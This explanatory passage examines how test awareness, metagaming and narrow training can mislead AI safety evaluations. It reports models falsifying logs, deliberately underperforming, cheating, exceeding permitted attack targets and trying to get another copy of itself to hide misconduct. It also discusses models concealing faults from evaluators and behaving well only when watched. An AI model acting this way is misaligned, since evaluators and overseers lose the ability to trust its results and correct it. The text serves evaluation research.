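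In two tests of OpenAI's o3, by contrast, the checkpoint with the better safety score did less *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late checkpoint from before safety training with the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of whether the model deliberately does badly on a quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that in the first test the model may still have had such thoughts but stopped writing them down.

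A ranking of many models would also need to account for general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for each of 46 models from ordinary benchmarks, then measured how closely it correlated with scores on safety benchmarks. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for ETHICS, a test of moral understanding, and 0.77 for SafetyBench. It was only 0.08 for a test of harmful requests and −0.86 for WMDP, a test for dangerous knowledge on which more capable models tended to score as less safe.

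Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.8 with a safety score and 0.7 with test awareness, and nothing else links the score to awareness. The score and awareness will then have a correlation of 0.56, even if recognising a test never changes what a model does. Models at the top of the ranking would tend to be more aware, but awareness would not have raised their scores. To find out whether awareness did raise scores, a tester would have to suppress it in all the models, rank them again and see which ones fell.

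### Training on cases like the test

A safety score can also mislead if the developer trained the model on cases similar to those in the test, even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

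Broader training carried over better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted to misbehave. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

A developer who compared these methods only on the original test could easily pick the narrow one. The separate audits, which served as a held-out test, exposed it. They would be less useful against test awareness, since a model that recognises the original test may recognise the audits too.

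### When visible faults disappear

In June 2026, METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, but worried that later models with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. It was reassured partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, had monitored the model's use inside the company, and had shared the incidents it found. Training against the written reasoning might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR also had specific reasons to worry, since Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct, and METR had seen it reason about the test environment.

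OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Within three months, the rate at which they did so fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than Sol did, even though it wrote down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

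The reply is that faults usually become rarer because training got better. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo had raised the same doubt about Sonnet 4.5, because it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the model's low deception rates. thezvi answered in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved in tests it could not have told apart from real use, so awareness was probably not the main cause. The results of Kutasov and colleagues also support the reply, because they show that some training improves conduct well beyond the cases it covers.

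METR and its critics can both be right, because a test that finds no faults can raise both the chance that they were fixed and the chance that the model is hiding them. Suppose that before testing a new model, an evaluator thinks there is a 45% chance that training has fixed the faults, a 5% chance that the model has learned to hide them, and a 50% chance that nothing has changed. If the faults no longer appear in the tests, the evaluator can rule out the last possibility. The chance of a real fix then doubles to 90%, and the chance of hidden faults doubles to 10%.

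*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a theory of why test results can't show which motive lies behind a model's behaviour. Training and selection act on what a model does, so they favour any motive that produces the rewarded behaviour. A model might leave a loophole alone because it wants to do the task properly, because it wants a good grade and expects the grader to check, or because it wants to be deployed and pursue some other aim later. If all three motives lead to the same behaviour in every test, choosing by score can't favour one over another. The model's motive then depends on which was more likely to arise in the first place. This argument is about what selection allows and provides no evidence that any current model has the third motive.

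The explanations predict different results when a model's awareness of being tested is suppressed. An evaluator could suppress this awareness in both Sol and Astra and repeat the test of impossible tasks, with random steering as a control. Astra's misconduct rate should stay near 0% if training fixed the fault, but rise towards Sol's if Astra was only recognising the test. If the rate rose to 30% with awareness suppressed and to 3% with random steering, awareness would account for about 27 points of hidden misconduct. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings for such tests, since without it they may soon be unable to verify safety claims.

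Records of real use are another check, and so far they are fairly reassuring. The six models Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved better in real use than in tests, whereas models that hid misconduct during tests would behave worse in real use. Models also seem to think about grading far less in real use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations with a model and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses. But a model can also behave well in real use because it expects to be monitored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working for a customer with sensitive data, which might conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged. Misconduct there would be especially hard to find because the developer would have few records to search.
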